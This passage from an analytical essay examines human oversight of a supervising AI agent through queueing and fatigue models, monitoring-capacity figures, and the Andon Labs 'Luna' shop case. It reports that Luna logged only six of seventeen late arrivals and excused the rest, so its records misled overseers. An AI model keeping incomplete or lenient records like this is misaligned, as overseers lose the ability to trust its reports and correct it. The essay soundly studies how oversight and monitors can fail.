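$$W=\frac{\lambda\,E[T^2]}{2\,(1-\lambda E[T])}.$$

The denominator shrinks as the team approaches full capacity, so waits rise sharply when everyone is nearly always busy. The numerator contains $E[T^2]$, the average of the *squared* task time, so a few very long tasks lengthen the wait disproportionately. For example, one reviewer might always need ten minutes, while another needs one minute nine times out of ten and 91 minutes the tenth time. Both average ten minutes, but tasks wait more than eight times as long for the second reviewer because any that arrive during a 91-minute task must wait for it to finish.

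Most AI-assisted tasks are quick, but rework makes a few very slow. With Bartolucci and Vivo's figures and 0.5 tasks arriving an hour, the average wait is 33 minutes if people do everything by hand and 42 minutes with the AI, even though the AI saves time on the average task. At 0.9 tasks an hour, the wait is about five hours by hand and three with the AI, because any time saved is valuable to a team close to its limit. The waits are equal at about 0.76 tasks an hour.

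If more work arrives than people could handle by hand, the AI can keep the queue from growing without limit only if review plus expected rework takes less time than the manual job, and only if enough tasks go through the AI. At 1.1 tasks an hour, the team in the example would have to route at least 61% of them through it. The AI's drafting speed doesn't affect either condition.

The model fits a supervising agent fairly well in allowing for an occasional very long correction, since a single misread guideline can spoil thousands of photographs. But it is too optimistic in assuming that escaped errors return to the people who missed them. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that an AI system will look artificially cheap if its errors land on customers or other departments instead. Many wrong passes would land on the engineers who train the car, who would have to deal with the bad labels or would fail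 to notice them, while the lead's queue stayed short.

### When skipping a check is sensible

The analysis so far is for a reviewer who spends the same time on every item. Bartolucci and Vivo also ask how a sensible reviewer would divide their time when some items look riskier than others.

Suppose the lead glances at a photograph and puts the chance of an error at $\pi$. Let $K$ be the cost of an escaped error, $\kappa$ the speed at which checking finds errors, and $\theta$ the cost of a minute of the lead's time, which depends on how much other work is waiting. The lead wants to make the total cost as small as possible:

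$$\theta r+K\pi e^{-\kappa r}.$$

The first moments of checking reduce the expected loss at a rate of $\kappa K\pi$ per minute. If that is less than $\theta$, the check isn't worth starting. The lead should therefore open only photographs whose risk is above

$$\pi^*=\frac{\theta}{\kappa K},$$

and should spend $\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln(\pi/\pi^*)$ minutes on each of those.

For example, suppose an escaped error is as bad as losing 100 minutes of the lead's time on a quiet day, and let $\kappa=1$. On a quiet day $\theta=1$, so the threshold is 1%. The lead spends 42 seconds checking a photograph with a 2% risk and 2.3 minutes checking one with a 10% risk. On a busy day each minute of checking also delays everything behind it, so let $\theta=3$. The threshold rises to 3%, so the lead skips the first photograph and spends 1.2 minutes on the second, though their risks haven't changed.

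The threshold for review can rise just when more tasks look risky. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's calculations, this happens even though the number of tasks stays the same. The reviewer has more to check and more rework to do, so the queue lengthens and each minute of the reviewer's time becomes more valuable. That feedback raises the threshold from 10.6% to 32.9%. A sensible reviewer would then pass an item unread even if it had a 30% chance of being wrong. The parameters are invented, so the percentages mean little by themselves, but a labelling project could easily have the same problem in a week when new guidelines confuse both the workers and the agent.

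The lead in the model knows that some unopened photographs are bad but leaves them because something else in the queue matters more. This isn't automation bias, since the lead isn't ignoring evidence about a particular photograph. Shortening the queue could help tell the two apart, because a rational lead would start checking more, while a biased lead might keep accepting the agent's scores even with time to spare. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment had no queue of patients waiting, so congestion is a poor explanation for what they did. The students in the flight simulator are a harder case, because every look at the gauges took attention away from the joystick.

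In real work, automation bias and too little review time probably combine. A lead who trusts the agent too much will underestimate $\pi$, and more photographs will fall below the threshold. Better information about the agent's errors can remedy that, but a lead who estimates the risk correctly and still can't get to the photographs needs more time or fewer photographs.

What counts as "rational" also depends on whose losses $K$ includes. Bartolucci and Vivo include harm to customers and legal exposure. A lead who confirms deductions from workers' pay may count only the trouble a complaint would cause the company. The lead's threshold will then be far too high from the worker's point of view, even if the lead reasons correctly.

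### A reviewer who tires

In the queueing model, a minute of checking is equally effective throughout the workday. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption in a simulation of a person who approves a coding agent's actions.

Turan labelled 125 possible actions by hand. Forty-two were safe, 52 needed a person's approval, and 31 should never run. The last two groups, two thirds of the total, count as dangerous. An automated guard gives every action a risk score from 0 to 100, lets those below a cutoff run, and sends the rest to a reviewer. Lowering the cutoff gives the reviewer more actions to check.

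The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. After that, each review makes the next one 2 percentage points less reliable, down to a minimum of 20%. After $\ell$ reviews the chance of catching a dangerous action is

$$\max\bigl(0.2,\;1-0.02\times\max(0,\ell-25)\bigr),$$

which is 60% after 45 reviews and 20% from the 65th onwards.

A dangerous action can get through because the guard never escalates it or because the tired reviewer approves it. Escalating more reduces the first problem and aggravates the second. Turan tried every cutoff, with reviewers who began to tire after 10, 25 or 50 reviews:

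| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at the best share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For the reviewer with a capacity of 25, sending everything lets through 57% of the dangerous actions, compared with 42% at the best rate. The low-risk actions use up attention that the reviewer needs for later dangerous ones.

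The best escalation rate, 64%, is still well beyond the reviewer's capacity. It means 80 reviews for 125 actions, more than three times the number the reviewer can do without tiring. The rate is this high because the guard is so poor at separating safe from dangerous actions in this set that it would have to escalate practically everything to avoid letting any danger through. Escalating still helps when the reviewer is exhausted, because the reviewer catches one in five dangerous actions that the guard would otherwise approve. With a better guard, the best rate would presumably be lower.

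All of this depends on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed, and Turan says that the result follows directly from that assumption. Nobody measured the 25 perfect reviews, the 2-point decline or the 20% minimum. If the reviewer never tired, escalating everything would be the safest policy in the simulation, because a review could only help.

Other curves are just as defensible. Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026). In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, they trained a system to divide image-classification tasks between an AI and a simulated expert. Their expert warms up before tiring, and in one version its accuracy starts at 80%, climbs to 95% and then falls towards 50%. With that curve, a lead shouldn't start the day with the hardest case, whereas Turan's curve gives no reason to wait. Zhang and colleagues based the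 general shape on psychological research, but they too simulated the people.

The measurements of approval fatigue don't fit either curve very well. The breast-screening experts caught as many cancers late in a run as early on, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session. Turan accepts that real reviewers also make mistakes when fresh, and so treats the simulated failure rates as too low. Only 2% of the photographs in the labelling project are wrong passes, whereas two thirds of the actions in Turan's simulation are dangerous. The simulation is a good reason not to assume that more escalation is always safer, but a company can't use it to decide how many cases to send its lead.

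### Hiring more reviewers while output grows

A company can always add human leads. Naito shows why this may only postpone the problem. If the work to review grows by a fixed percentage each year and the number of reviewers grows by a fixed amount, the work eventually exceeds their capacity, however much time they had to spare at first. At 30% growth a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity once buys

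$$\frac{\ln 2}{\ln 1.3}\approx2.6\text{ years}.$$

Even a permanent 95% cut in the work would add only about 11 years if the rest kept growing at the same rate. Slowing the growth helps more. If capacity is constant, halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time that remains.

Naito's argument is about institutions where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals. Applications to the Japan Patent Office reached 82,188 in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A labelling company, by contrast, decides how many people it hires, so it can stop hiring before the lead runs out of time to review their work. It has less control if the workers are AI agents and the supervising agent can add more by itself.

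AI companies' agents already produce far more output than people can read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week as potentially harmful, and that people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people read about one in a million of all transcripts, or fewer. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its agents' internal coding sessions went to review.

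These shares aren't error rates. Most of the sessions are probably harmless, and automated filters choose which flagged transcripts people see, so those 50 transcripts should be more suspicious than average. But hiring more reviewers would hardly close the gap on its own. If each transcript took ten minutes to read, reading all the flagged ones would take more than 400 people working full time, and they still wouldn't see anything the monitors had failed to flag.

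## When the lead sees the workers only through the agent

A lead with enough time to study every escalation may still know little about the workers, because the agent chooses the cases and writes the descriptions. Suppose 200 workers label 4,000 photographs in a day. The agent escalates 100 and decides the other 3,900 itself, approving bad work in 78 of them. The lead reviews all 100 escalations, finds the agent's recommendation wrong in five, and concludes that the agent is right 95% of the time. That figure covers only the cases the agent was unsure about. It would still be 95% if the agent had approved bad work in 780 cases instead of 78, because the lead sees none of those approvals.

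Wrong flags sometimes reach the queue, but they arrive with the agent's reasons. A summary might state that worker 4412 has missed a cyclist for the third time this week, which sounds much worse than a single mistake. But if the agent keeps mistaking reflections in shop windows for cyclists, all three flags come from the same fault, and the earlier two are not further evidence against the worker. The lead can find this out only by opening the two earlier photographs as well as the latest one.

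Rankings can hide an error that affects every worker. If the agent marks every correct scooter label as wrong, and all the workers get about the same number of scooters, their scores fall together and the same workers stay at the top and bottom. The group's average drops, but a lead who sees only scores could easily blame the drop on careless work.

What the lead knows about the workers also depends on when the agent asks for help. *On Running a Real Business* is a post in the name of Luna, the AI agent that manages the San Francisco shop Andon Market. The post lists broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic uncertainty as reasons for Luna to consult the people above it, whom it calls the Board. Luna reported a broken checkout tool to the Board immediately but changed employees' schedules without human approval. Under rules like these, the agent reports problems that stop it from working.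 If it wrongly believes that an employee is doing fine, it can keep working and has no reason to ask.

### Luna and the late employee

Andon Labs, the start-up that owns the shop, opened it in April 2026 to test whether an AI agent could run a business and manage people. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude models, had a $100,000 budget and a corporate card, and interviewed about 20 applicants over video calls with its camera off. It hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026). Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay.

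Luna also wrote an employee handbook. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human* reports that, under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could bring a written warning, and further lateness could lead to reduced hours or dismissal. Luna later lost track of the handbook.

One employee was late for 17 of the 23 shifts that had a recorded arrival time, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late on a Sunday while working alone. Luna formally logged six of the late arrivals and quietly excused the other eleven, according to Assodigitale's *San Francisco, l'agente AI Luna licenzia per la prima volta un dipendente* (2026). Anyone who relied on Luna's log would have thought the employee was late for about a quarter of those shifts, when the true figure was about three quarters.

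People at Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna found the rules and proposed a documented verbal warning, because it had no earlier formal step on file. Staff then told it that formal conversations had already taken place. Профиль's *ИИ-агент впервые уволил человека*, a Russian article on the shop's management logs, reports that they happened offline. The manager also asked Luna to consider whether the shop was really the right place for the employee, which Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson admitted was a leading question. Luna then recommended dismissal and offered a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan as an alternative. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

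Andon Labs published its own account, *AI bosses are slow to fire and quick to hire*, on 14 August. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes a passage in which the company calls the dismissal "a single event and admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". Press accounts disagree about whether Luna gave warnings first. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* says Luna issued progressive warnings for months, whereas Mint reports that it excused each late arrival and gave no warning. The offline conversations may explain the difference if the warnings came from people.

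The dismissal may well have been justified. Petersson said a human boss would have done it much sooner, and Felix Carson, who works at the shop and strongly dislikes having an AI manager, agreed. But Andon Labs' review at the end was a weak check on Luna, because Andon Labs had influenced the decision by supplying the missing facts and hinting at the answer.

The more useful check came earlier, from staff who knew things about the employee that weren't in Luna's files. Andon Labs also has an automated monitor that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the company when Luna breaks a rule. If those instructions didn't include the handbook, the monitor would not have flagged months of leniency.

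Luna seems to have kept stricter records once it had a dismissal to support. When the employee left the shop empty during a shift, Luna reported to the Board that this "reinforces the separation already greenlit". An empty shop is more serious than a late opening, so a sterner entry was reasonable. Still, a lead who read only the log would have found a full account of this incident and no record of most of the late arrivals. Luna was still lenient about lateness in July, when it was running on Claude Fable 5. An employee who had announced a half-hour delay opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged it as "no issue", News Anyway reports.

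The case shows that an agent's log can leave out most of a problem, but it involves only one employee in one shop, so it can't show how often that happens. Human oversight was also unusually easy there, because with so few employees, people at the company could look into one person's record and talk to them. A lead with 200 remote labellers couldn't do that for each one, although a worker who was late three times out of four would stand out in a table of 200 arrival times. Andon Labs also had a reason to publicise the story. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market the start-up.

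### One misreading across 200 workers

LobsterBlog, commenting on Andon Labs' research, reports that the AI manager said "no worries" all 27 times an employee was late, so the late employee wasn't getting special treatment. A habit like that costs a small shop some morning sales, but an agent supervising a large group would apply it to everyone.

Suppose ten human supervisors each have 20 labellers and a 10% chance of misreading the rule on scooters. A supervisor who misreads it misjudges all 20 of their workers. If a single agent supervises all 200 labellers, it may also have a 10% chance of misreading the rule, but if it does, it misjudges all 200.

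| | Workers misjudged on average | Chance that nobody is misjudged | Chance that all 200 are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten human supervisors | 20 | 35% | 1 in 10 billion |
| One agent | 20 | 90% | 10% |

The average is the same, and most of the time the company with the agent has no problem. But when it has one, the whole group is affected. The company with ten supervisors will usually misjudge some workers, but rarely more than 40.

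The ten supervisors won't be fully independent in practice, because they went to the same training session and read the same ambiguous sentence in the guidelines. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two supervisors' mistakes. The standard deviation of the number of misjudged workers, which measures how far a typical outcome is from the average of 20, is then

$$60\sqrt{0.1+0.9\rho}.$$

This gives 19 workers if the supervisors err independently, 36 if $\rho=0.3$, and 60 if they all make the same mistakes, as with the single agent. Badly written guidelines can therefore make ten people nearly as risky as one agent, by leading them to make similar mistakes. The agent may also be less consistent than the example assumes, since a language model can judge two similar photographs differently.

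When a single agent supervises all the workers, the company has no second team to compare them with, but it can find a shared error more easily by checking the work directly. Suppose one photograph in 100 contains a scooter, and the lead labels a random sample of 300. If the agent misjudges every scooter, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one error. If only one of ten human supervisors misjudges them, the chance is 26%. At 30 seconds a photograph, the sample would take two and a half hours, and the lead would have to know the scooter rule and judge each picture before seeing the agent's score.

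Correcting the error is easier too. The company can rewrite one instruction and have the agent score every scooter again overnight, whereas it would have to retrain a human supervisor and recheck that person's old decisions by hand. But Luna lost track of rules it had written, so a company would have to check later that the agent was still following the correction. Rescoring the photographs also wouldn't give labellers back the work they had lost because of their low scores.

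A company can also replay an agent's decision from a saved state, which it can't do with a human supervisor. Andon Labs did this for Luna's dismissal decision with seven AI models, and most would have made the same choice, according to the company's post reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. This suggests that the recommendation wasn't a quirk of one model. But all seven worked from Luna's saved record, so if something important was missing from it, they could all agree and be wrong. A second model is a better check if it also gets the original photographs or clock-in times.

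### How workers adapt to the score

Workers learn what a system measures and change how they work. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) draws on two years of research with Amazon warehouse workers, including 16 interviews and observation of their online communities. Software in these warehouses tracks each person's work by combining data from devices and barcodes on products and badges. The recorded work doesn't always match what people did, and someone has to resolve the discrepancy. Workers resist the system with what they call "tricks".

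Cheon and Erickson interpret the tricks as "work games", a concept from the sociologist Michael Burawoy's study of a factory where workers made a game of beating their quotas. Winning relieved the boredom and produced more for the company. A worker who plays to a score may therefore be helping the employer, as long as the score measures what the employer needs. The interviews with 16 people are good evidence that workers adapt and of how they think about it, but the interviews can't show how much the tricks distort the figures managers see.

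The labelling project's quality score misses some errors because the agent often overlooks cyclists hidden behind vans. Suppose one labeller searches each picture carefully, finishes 20 an hour, and misses a hidden cyclist in 1% of them. Another finishes 30 an hour and misses one in 4%. If the agent notices none of these misses, both get the same quality score and the faster one looks more productive, which gives the careful labeller good reason to speed up.

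The quality of the work can fall even if neither labeller works any differently. If each does half the photographs, 2.5% of them have a missing cyclist. If the agent rewards speed by giving the faster labeller three quarters of the work, the share rises to 3.25%. The lead sees higher output at the same quality score and would probably approve of the new allocation.

A language model that reads workers' comments might be open to other tricks. For instance, labellers could learn that the agent is more likely to pass a doubtful box with a confident note beside it. The warehouse study can't show whether this happens, because its system tracks physical work and doesn't judge arguments.

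### Workers' objections as a second check

Workers know things that the agent doesn't, and the lead can learn them from the workers' objections. University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research on how Wikipedia's contributors dealt with ClueBot, a program that caught about 70% of the edits identified as vandalism and sometimes overruled contributors. Contributors objected in public debates while Wikipedia was deciding whether to approve the bot. Its developers then refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its judgments. The objections went to people who could change the program, and the contributors were volunteers with no wages at risk.

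Several objections to the same rule are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the agent has misread the scooter rule. If it has, each of the 200 labellers has a 2% chance of complaining about scooters that week. If it hasn't, each has a 0.2% chance. The number of complaints then changes the picture quickly:

| Complaints about scooters | Chance that the agent misread the rule |
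|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 85% |
| 5 | 98% |

A single complaint leaves the chance below the original 2%, because the silence of the other 199 workers is some evidence that the rule is fine. The calculation assumes that workers decide separately whether to complain, so four complaints from friends who had discussed the rule would count for less.

Someone has to put the complaints together, though. If each goes to the agent as a separate dispute about one photograph, the agent may apply the same misreading four times and close all four. The lead's dashboard might then show four resolved disputes. Sending complaints straight to the lead, sorted by the rule they concern, would avoid this but would take some of the lead's review time.

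Silence is also reassuring only if workers feel free to speak. In the example, the chance that nobody complains about a misread rule is about 2%. If fear of losing work makes everyone a tenth as likely to complain, it rises to 67%. According to Профиль, Carson called working for an AI manager disgusting but said he was there because he needed a job. Someone in that position may decide an unfair score isn't worth disputing. The risk is greater for labellers whose next week's work depends on the agent they would be complaining about.

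Some data workers are unlikely to get an answer even if they speak up. Victoria, the data worker in Bianet's account, asked an unresponsive team lead questions that were both requests for help and early warnings about the instructions. If workers can't ask a person what a guideline means, the company may not find out that it is unclear until the labels are wrong.

Objections are less useful for catching wrong passes, but co-workers sometimes have a reason to report those. A shop assistant who has to cover for a late colleague might complain that the manager is too lenient. A labeller working at home usually doesn't see anyone else's photographs, so the labelling company can't expect its labellers to report each other's wrong passes.

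The person who hears an objection must also be able to act on it. In an older case that The Conversation describes, a worker named Diallo lost his job because a previous manager hadn't renewed his contract on a new computer system, and other automated systems then carried out the dismissal. His managers couldn't explain the dismissal or overrule it.

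## How responsibility and skill weaken over time

Diallo's managers knew something was wrong but had no power to fix it. A human lead who does have that power may still stop using it, either because the decisions no longer feel like the lead's own or because the lead can no longer tell good work from bad. Each problem can occur without the other. For example, an expert labeller who can still judge the scores can come to see them as the agent's responsibility.

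### An AI tool or an AI "employee"

Some companies now give their AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Boston University and Boston Consulting Group, tested whether this changes how carefully managers check an agent's work. Managers in human resources and finance had 20 minutes to review five job descriptions or budget documents with planted errors. One group read that the drafts came from an AI tool, another that they came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that they came from Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same in all three groups.

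Across the 813 managers in the analysis, the "AI employee" label had no significant average effect on any main outcome. It had an effect only among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts, about 23% of those surveyed. The last column of the table adds the estimated effect of the "AI employee" label to the average for the "AI tool" label.

| Managers with AI agents on the chart at work | AI tool | AI employee |
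|---|---|---|
| Share of errors found | 37% | 30% |
| Accuracy score, which also penalises false alarms | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another review when asking could cost them money | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) gives similar figures without mentioning that they apply only to this subgroup. Probably only about 60 managers in the subgroup saw each label, and the evidence for the shift in responsibility is weaker than the evidence for the extra reviews. Managers in the subgroup also tended to work at larger firms and use AI more often. Wiles and colleagues checked whether AI use, industry or company size could explain the result and found that none produced the same pattern.

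In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares the effect to naming a spreadsheet. Wiles says people normally blame themselves for a mistake they find in a spreadsheet, but if they start calling it Steve, they may come to believe that Steve made the mistake. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that one manager's company has an agent called Kevin, and that when something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake.

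The extra requests for review are harder to interpret, because asking for help was often the right choice. A request earned the manager money if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and the average manager found fewer than half. In this subgroup, the "AI employee" label also made managers' requests correspond more closely to how badly they had done. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, quotes co-author Matthew Kropp, who describes the requests as people "passing the buck". The lead of a labelling project may have nobody to ask for a review.

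A 20-minute task can't show whether responsibility gradually shifts towards an agent over months. The subgroup result fits the idea that managers get used to treating an agent as a colleague, but companies that treat agents this way may also attract or select different managers. The result is still relevant to the labelling project because its agent has a defined role and real authority over people. The label was also the smaller problem, since even managers who thought they were checking a tool's work missed more than half of the errors.

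### What the lead has to answer for

A company could respond by telling the lead plainly that they are accountable, but whether this helps seems to depend on what they are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a simulated flight task like the one in their earlier experiment. They held some students accountable for their overall performance and others for the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups made fewer errors of automation bias than students who weren't held accountable for anything. Students held accountable for response speed, or for keeping the symbol on the moving target, showed no such improvement.

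Asking a lead to explain every Monday why the queue is so long makes them accountable for speed. If they instead have to explain why they confirmed a particular removal, they are accountable for accuracy and have a reason to open the photographs first. Having to explain a decision may also work differently from a bonus, which had no consistent effect on the people who checked emissions figures. The students flew only briefly in a laboratory, though, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit would last through a year of regular work.

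### Blamed more while controlling less

Accountability can also go wrong in the opposite direction, when the nearest person takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve stuck open. The operators received much of the blame, although the light on their panel showed only that the control system had sent the valve the command to close.

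According to *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), simply pairing an employee with an AI can lead observers to see the employee as mainly responsible, even when this is unwarranted, probably because they see the human as the one who was free to choose. This is compatible with Wiles and colleagues' result because they asked managers about their own responsibility, and a lead can feel less responsible while others hold them more responsible.

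The lead may have less freedom to choose than it appears from outside. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) compares AI in healthcare, finance and management. Healthcare professionals expected to evaluate the AI's suggestions and override some of them, whereas workplaces using AI in management expected people to follow its output and required them to justify departing from it.

A simple calculation shows what such a rule can do. Suppose the lead expects three times as much trouble from wrongly overruling the agent as from wrongly confirming its decision, because only the first requires a signed justification. If $p$ is the chance that the agent is wrong, overruling is the safer choice for the lead only when

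$$p\times 1>(1-p)\times 3,$$

which means when $p$ is above 75%. A lead who thinks a worker is 60% likely to have done nothing wrong would still be safer confirming the removal. Automation bias isn't the problem here, since the lead has weighed the evidence and doubts the agent. If the case later reaches a court or a newspaper, the wrong confirmation turns out to be far more costly than the lead expected, and the lead's name is on it.

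A lead can take the blame without being in a moral crumple zone. Someone who has 2.2 seconds for each photograph can't reasonably answer for a missed cyclist, but it is reasonable to hold a lead responsible for a removal if they confirm only one a week, can see the worker's whole file and have the authority to refuse.

### Bainbridge's argument about lost practice

Even a lead who feels fully responsible may gradually become less able to judge the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the reasons in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who run factories and other industrial plants. The argument has roughly these steps:

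1. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate. The person keeps the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails.
2. Taking over can demand more skill than the ordinary job did, because systems tend to fail when conditions are unusual.
3. Skills fade without practice, and the system now does the work that used to provide the practice.
4. A person who has only been watching also has a poorer grasp of the current situation than one who has been doing the work.
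5. People are bad at watching for long periods when almost nothing happens.

Better automation can therefore leave a person less prepared for the failures that remain. Bainbridge added that the most successful systems may require the most spending on training because they rarely need human help.

The fourth step applies less to a lead than to a plant operator, who may have only minutes to prevent an accident. A disputed photograph can usually wait until the lead understands it. The third step matters most for a supervising agent, because a lead who never labels photographs may slowly forget how the guidelines apply and where labels usually go wrong.

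### What happened to doctors who used AI

The best-known evidence for the third step comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look through the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen, and switched it on only on certain days. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without the software in roughly the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

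Before they had the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. After its introduction, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients when working without it. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change.

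The study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and that busier doctors may have found less. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study has no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, so nobody can check whether they hurried. The largest drops also came at the two centres that started with the highest detection rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway.

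Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of nearly 28 years. The doctors may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to having help. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. If so, the decline may reflect a weaker sense of responsibility more than a loss of skill, and it might be easier to reverse.

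A Norwegian trial fits this reading. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. It measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
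|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the software was removed than before they started using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may fade once doctors stop using the software entirely, since the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to depend on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

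The lead's position is more like that of the Polish doctors, because a labelling company doesn't plan to remove its agent. But the doctors still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies unaided, so the lead gets much less practice than they did. The lead is more likely to forget the finer points of the guidelines than how to notice cyclists, which anyone who walks down a street keeps practising.

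### When the next lead has always worked for the agent

The Polish doctors had all learned their skill before the software existed, and the labelling company's first lead probably spent years drawing boxes before the agent arrived. Bainbridge saw the same thing in industry, where automated plants depended on operators who had once run them by hand, but their successors would never have done so. If a fifth of the leads who have this experience leave each year, about a third will remain after five years and a tenth after ten.

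Their replacements are likely to be promoted workers who have only worked under the agent. This may not make them less skilled. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors trained with AI to doctors trained conventionally, and the AI-trained doctors scored better on quality measures in later colonoscopies. Only six doctors took part, so this is weak evidence. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors improved while they had the software but kept no significant gain afterwards. These results give little support to the fear that learners who use AI end up less capable.

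But when software marks a spot on a screen, the doctor still decides what it is. A supervising agent also decides whether the finished work is acceptable, so workers learn its standard along with its mistakes. If the agent has always misread the scooter rule, a new labeller has no reason to think the rule means anything else.

The agent's scores can also influence who becomes the next lead. A company that promotes people based on those scores would choose the fast labeller from the earlier example over the careful one, even though the fast one is worse at spotting what the agent misses.

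### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and go further, claiming that overseeing agents damages the abilities it requires. An overseer needs to know the task, follow what the agent is doing, and think critically about its results. But agents produce more intermediate steps than anyone can follow, and much of the overseer's job is approving them. The overseer therefore has fewer chances to look for evidence or work through a problem, and approval fatigue makes it harder to use those that remain. As skill and critical thinking decline, errors become harder to spot.

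They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train or evaluate AI systems. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make careful review even less likely. In the earlier example with 100 workers, if the company treated every pass the lead didn't overturn as correct, it would be training the agent on 34 mistakes a day.

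Nobody has shown this loop operating from start to finish, and Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a potential one. Their evidence that skills decline comes largely from people who used AI to do their own work, such as writing essays, and from developers' accounts of how tedious supervision is. Checking someone else's work is different and can teach the checker something. The programmers who looked for silent defects in an agent's code got better at it after seeing their early results. That improvement happened within a single session, but it suggests that the damage depends heavily on whether overseers find out what they missed and can learn from it.

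Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives the user results to evaluate, whereas an agent acts while the user is still trying to keep up. They also argue that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. The first argument is weaker when the work isn't urgent, as with photographs that can wait until tomorrow. The second applies well to a lead who has spent a year learning one agent's typical mistakes and then gets a new version that makes different ones.

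### When the automated check is better

Some lost skills don't matter. Hardly anyone minds if accountants have become slower at long division, because calculators are reliably better at it. One might say the same about a lead's skill at finding missing cyclists if a supervising agent finds them better than any lead could.

The Polish figures don't suggest that the software more than made up for the decline in the doctors' unaided detection rate. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 22.4% without it in the same months and 28.4% before they had it. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance once the analysis accounts for other factors, and the rush of patients may have lowered both later figures.

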